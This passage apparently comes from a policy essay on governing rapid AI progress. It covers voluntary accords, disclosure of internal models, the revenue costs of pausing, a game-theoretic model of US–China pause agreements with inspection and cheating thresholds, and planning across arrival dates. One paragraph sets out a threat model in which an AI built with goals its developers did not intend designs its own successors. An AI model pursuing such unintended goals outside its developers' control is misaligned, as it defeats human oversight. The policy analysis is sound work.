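The main weakness of embedded evaluators is that they can't stop anything. They depend on companies for access, and on governments or the public to act on bad news. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it doesn't fix the evaluators' weakness. It may still be useful, because companies that have auditors in place before a takeoff won't have to spend its first months negotiating with them.

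### Reporting on unreleased models

Governments can't respond to a takeoff until they detect it, and they will detect it late if they only see publicly released models. Anthropic has urged other developers to publish figures like its own on how much research AI does, though such figures will be hard to compare until companies agree on how to measure this.

A government could start by requiring companies to disclose facts that are easier to verify, such as the date on which most employees got access to a new model and the model's scores on an agreed set of tests. Officials could then see whether the gap between internal and public models was growing. A company that let its staff use a model for six months before releasing it would have to disclose those facts at the start of the six months.

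Companies object that their figures could help rivals. That is a good reason to give sensitive figures to a government office in confidence, but not to withhold them from everyone. A more serious worry is that reports showing one company far ahead might lead other companies or countries to rush. Officials would also need enough expertise to understand what they receive, which is why CFG's list of what Europe must build starts with deeper technical knowledge throughout government.

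Investors already receive some of this information. NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom* reports that the risk section of Anthropic's share prospectus ran to 97 pages and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." The company's statement that it had crossed its threshold also came in a filing for investors. Such filings disclose what a company thinks might go wrong, but they don't require it to stop.

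### Slowing down and pausing

Lifland and his colleagues at AI Futures Project go further than Amodei. In their November forecast, they call it incredibly urgent to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced AI. Ideally, they want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Their reason is that companies are not on track to build a SAR with the goals its developers intend, and a SAR with other goals would then design its own successors.

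No such pause had happened by the time they wrote. OpenAI's pauses in August and September were one company's response to security problems, and by November Epoch AI was already testing a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

A company that slows down alone quickly loses revenue. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. If Anthropic released no models for six months, it would have none left in the age group that brings in most of its revenue. It has also committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, regardless of its sales. It tells investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to rivals without such limits. Models that anyone can download are only about four months behind the best closed ones on average, so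 customers would soon have alternatives.

Governments fear a similar loss at the level of countries. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines that fear with a mathematical model of two rival countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. At full speed, the model's takeoff takes 18 months to go from an Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), so it starts and ends earlier than takeoff as defined here. The stock of chips doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. Stronger AI also makes research more productive. The first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half only three.

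The model's risk figures are assumptions, mostly taken from a worked example by AI Futures Project. In the model, a single country that goes at full speed has a 75% chance of a catastrophe during takeoff, and three quarters of that risk falls in the last three months. Safety research lowers the risk at every later stage, so a pause is useful if that research continues.

In this model, the leader can pause for 12 months before the follower catches up, even though its lead is only six months. The follower gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader, so it has less and less to copy once the leader stops. If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80%. A 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers it to 29%, nearly as much as a 12-month pause by both, which lowers it to 27%. If the leader paused for longer than that on its own, the follower would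 overtake it.

Those gains depend on Gan's assumption that the first country to reach TED-AI safely can end the danger from the other, perhaps by intervening to stop it. If each country's takeoff instead runs to completion, the risk after a two-year mutual pause is 79% rather than 7%. A pause would then do almost nothing to reduce the world's risk unless the follower also made its AI safe.

In Gan's model, limits on the pace of development can even increase risk. One rule slows development whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling. Another makes researchers use AI that is some months out of date. With no foreign rival, the first rule cuts the leader's risk from 75% to 65%, and the second cuts it to 68%. With a rival racing, the first raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, and the second raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff, so the follower catches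 up just when AI is most dangerous. Fixing the shares of chips for the whole takeoff, at 5% for making AI more capable and 25% for safety, lowers the global risk to 41%.

The exact percentages deserve little trust, but it is plausible that a country with a lead would do better to slow down early and evenly than to slow down sharply near the end. An early slowdown is harder politically, because the public and officials will find a slowdown easiest to accept once AI looks dangerous.

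Better security also gives the leader more time. Halving the rate at which ideas reach the follower lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to about 15. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for a SAR trained in the near future, and maybe the model itself, which would leave the leader without a real lead to use for a pause.

### An international agreement

The most detailed proposal Gan considers is Plan A, from AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts and resume in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, training takes place only in audited facilities, and research is transparent.

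The group later forecast, in November, that TED-AI could well arrive before 2028, at least a year before the countries in Plan A reach their agreement. This explains why Lifland and colleagues now want companies to pause first. The terms of the agreement could still be right, but governments would have to start much sooner.

Verification is the hardest part, because satellites can find large data centres but can't show whether the chips inside are training a harmless model or a dangerous one. CFG fears that countries may agree to rigorous checks only after a serious incident.

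In Gan's model, checks become harder as a pause goes on, because the two countries stop making AI more capable but chips keep accumulating. A secret programme that starts later therefore catches up faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 months if it started after two. The leader has the same amount of time to discover the programme and respond.

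To see when an agreement would hold, Gan gives each outcome a value on an arbitrary scale. A country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time, and 1.0 if both race. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country starts again and both are back in a race. A country has no reason to cheat if

q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

where q is the chance that inspectors discover the cheating in time. This requires q to be at least 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%.

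The chance of discovery depends on how intensive the inspections are and how long the inspectors have. If inspectors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, their chance of finding it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For that to reach 32%, m × w must be at least 0.383. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m on the same scale, and neither will accept a loss of more than 1.5, which is what it gains when both pause instead of racing. So m can't exceed 0.056, and the inspectors need at least 6.9 months. The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, enough monitoring would lower each country's payoff by more than it gains from the pause.

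| Change to Gan's baseline | How long both countries would keep to the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | Until month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Until month 31.8, when too little of the 36-month pause remains for cheating to succeed |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | They would never start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Until month 10.9 |
| Chips double every three months | Until month 10.9 |
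| Both do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | Until month 25.5 |
| The follower has as many chips as the leader | They would never start |

Gan chose the values of the outcomes and says that no evidence guides some of them, so these dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. If governments believed the model's 80% risk from a race, a leader who discovered cheating early in the pause would rather keep waiting than start a race, so its threat to respond would not be credible. The agreement would then hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The 32% chance of discovery is enough to discourage cheating, but a secret programme that went ahead anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

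Being overtaken during the pause might not be decisive either. In the baseline, a follower that cheated from the first day would pass the frozen leader, but the leader would still reach TED-AI first after resuming. The calculation matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it to attack.

Whatever values the model uses, growth in chips makes a pause steadily harder to police, so an agreement should limit chips as well as training. If the follower's stock of chips stopped growing, its catch-up time in the model would stop shrinking, and a five-year pause like Plan A's would be much easier to sustain. Countries could also agree to shorter pauses and renew them only if inspections were still good enough.

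The US government's position makes any of this difficult in the near term. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, and Trump rejects a slowdown because he wants to keep America's lead over China. Gan's results partly support that concern, since a country that pauses alone for too long loses its lead. They also suggest that the United States could gain from a mutual pause while it is still ahead, because countries with equally capable AI find an agreement much harder to keep.

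### Planning for several arrival dates

Governments and companies have to prepare without knowing whether AI will take over AI research in 2027, around 2030 or much later. The table below compares their options, assuming a medium-speed takeoff.

| Action | If it arrives in 2027 | Around 2030 | Later | When to start | Cost if arrival is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators and reports on internal models | Useful | Useful | Useful | Now | Staff time and some risk of leaks |
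| Better security and monitoring of AI agents | Useful, though incomplete | Useful | Useful | Now | Money and somewhat slower research |
| Agreed triggers and a named decision-maker | Useful | Useful | Useful | Now | Some false alarms, and regular revision |
| A law that lets an agency stop dangerous training | Useful only if it passes quickly | Useful | Useful | Now | Rules that may fit the wrong technology |
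| Ways to verify chips and training across borders | Mostly too late | Useful | Useful | Now | Research money, perhaps for an outdated design |
| A long pause | Possibly essential | Depends on the evidence | Not yet needed | Prepare now, decide on triggers | Delayed benefits, lost revenue and perhaps a lost lead |

The first three actions are useful whenever AI arrives, and governments and companies would lose little by taking them too soon. Laws and verification also need an early start because they take a long time, probably too long to do much good if AI arrives on the earliest timeline.

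If verification takes three years to develop, work that starts in January 2027 will finish in January 2030, and work that starts a year later will finish in January 2031. The earlier start helps only if countries first need verification during 2030, because that is the only year when the start date determines whether it is ready. If the chance of that is 10%, starting now is worthwhile as long as the extra cost is less than a tenth of what verification would be worth that year. The extra cost is probably small, since most of the money would otherwise be spent a year later.

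Someone who thinks 2027 is likely should therefore put most effort into what can work within months, while someone who expects 2035 can give more to treaties and careful laws. They can agree on evaluators, security and triggers without being sure of the date. They will disagree most about a long pause, because it is the only action in the table that could be essential in the first case and very damaging in the last. Preparing for a pause is much less disruptive than carrying one out. Companies can work out in advance which training runs they would stop, how they would keep serving customers and what evidence would let them resume, and a government can decide who has the authority to order a pause.

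Laws can also allow for a takeoff that comes later than expected. Legislators could require an agency to review the technical rules every six months, and let the most burdensome powers expire after a few years unless the legislature renews them. A power could expire just before it is needed, so expiry should depend on measured AI progress as well as elapsed time.
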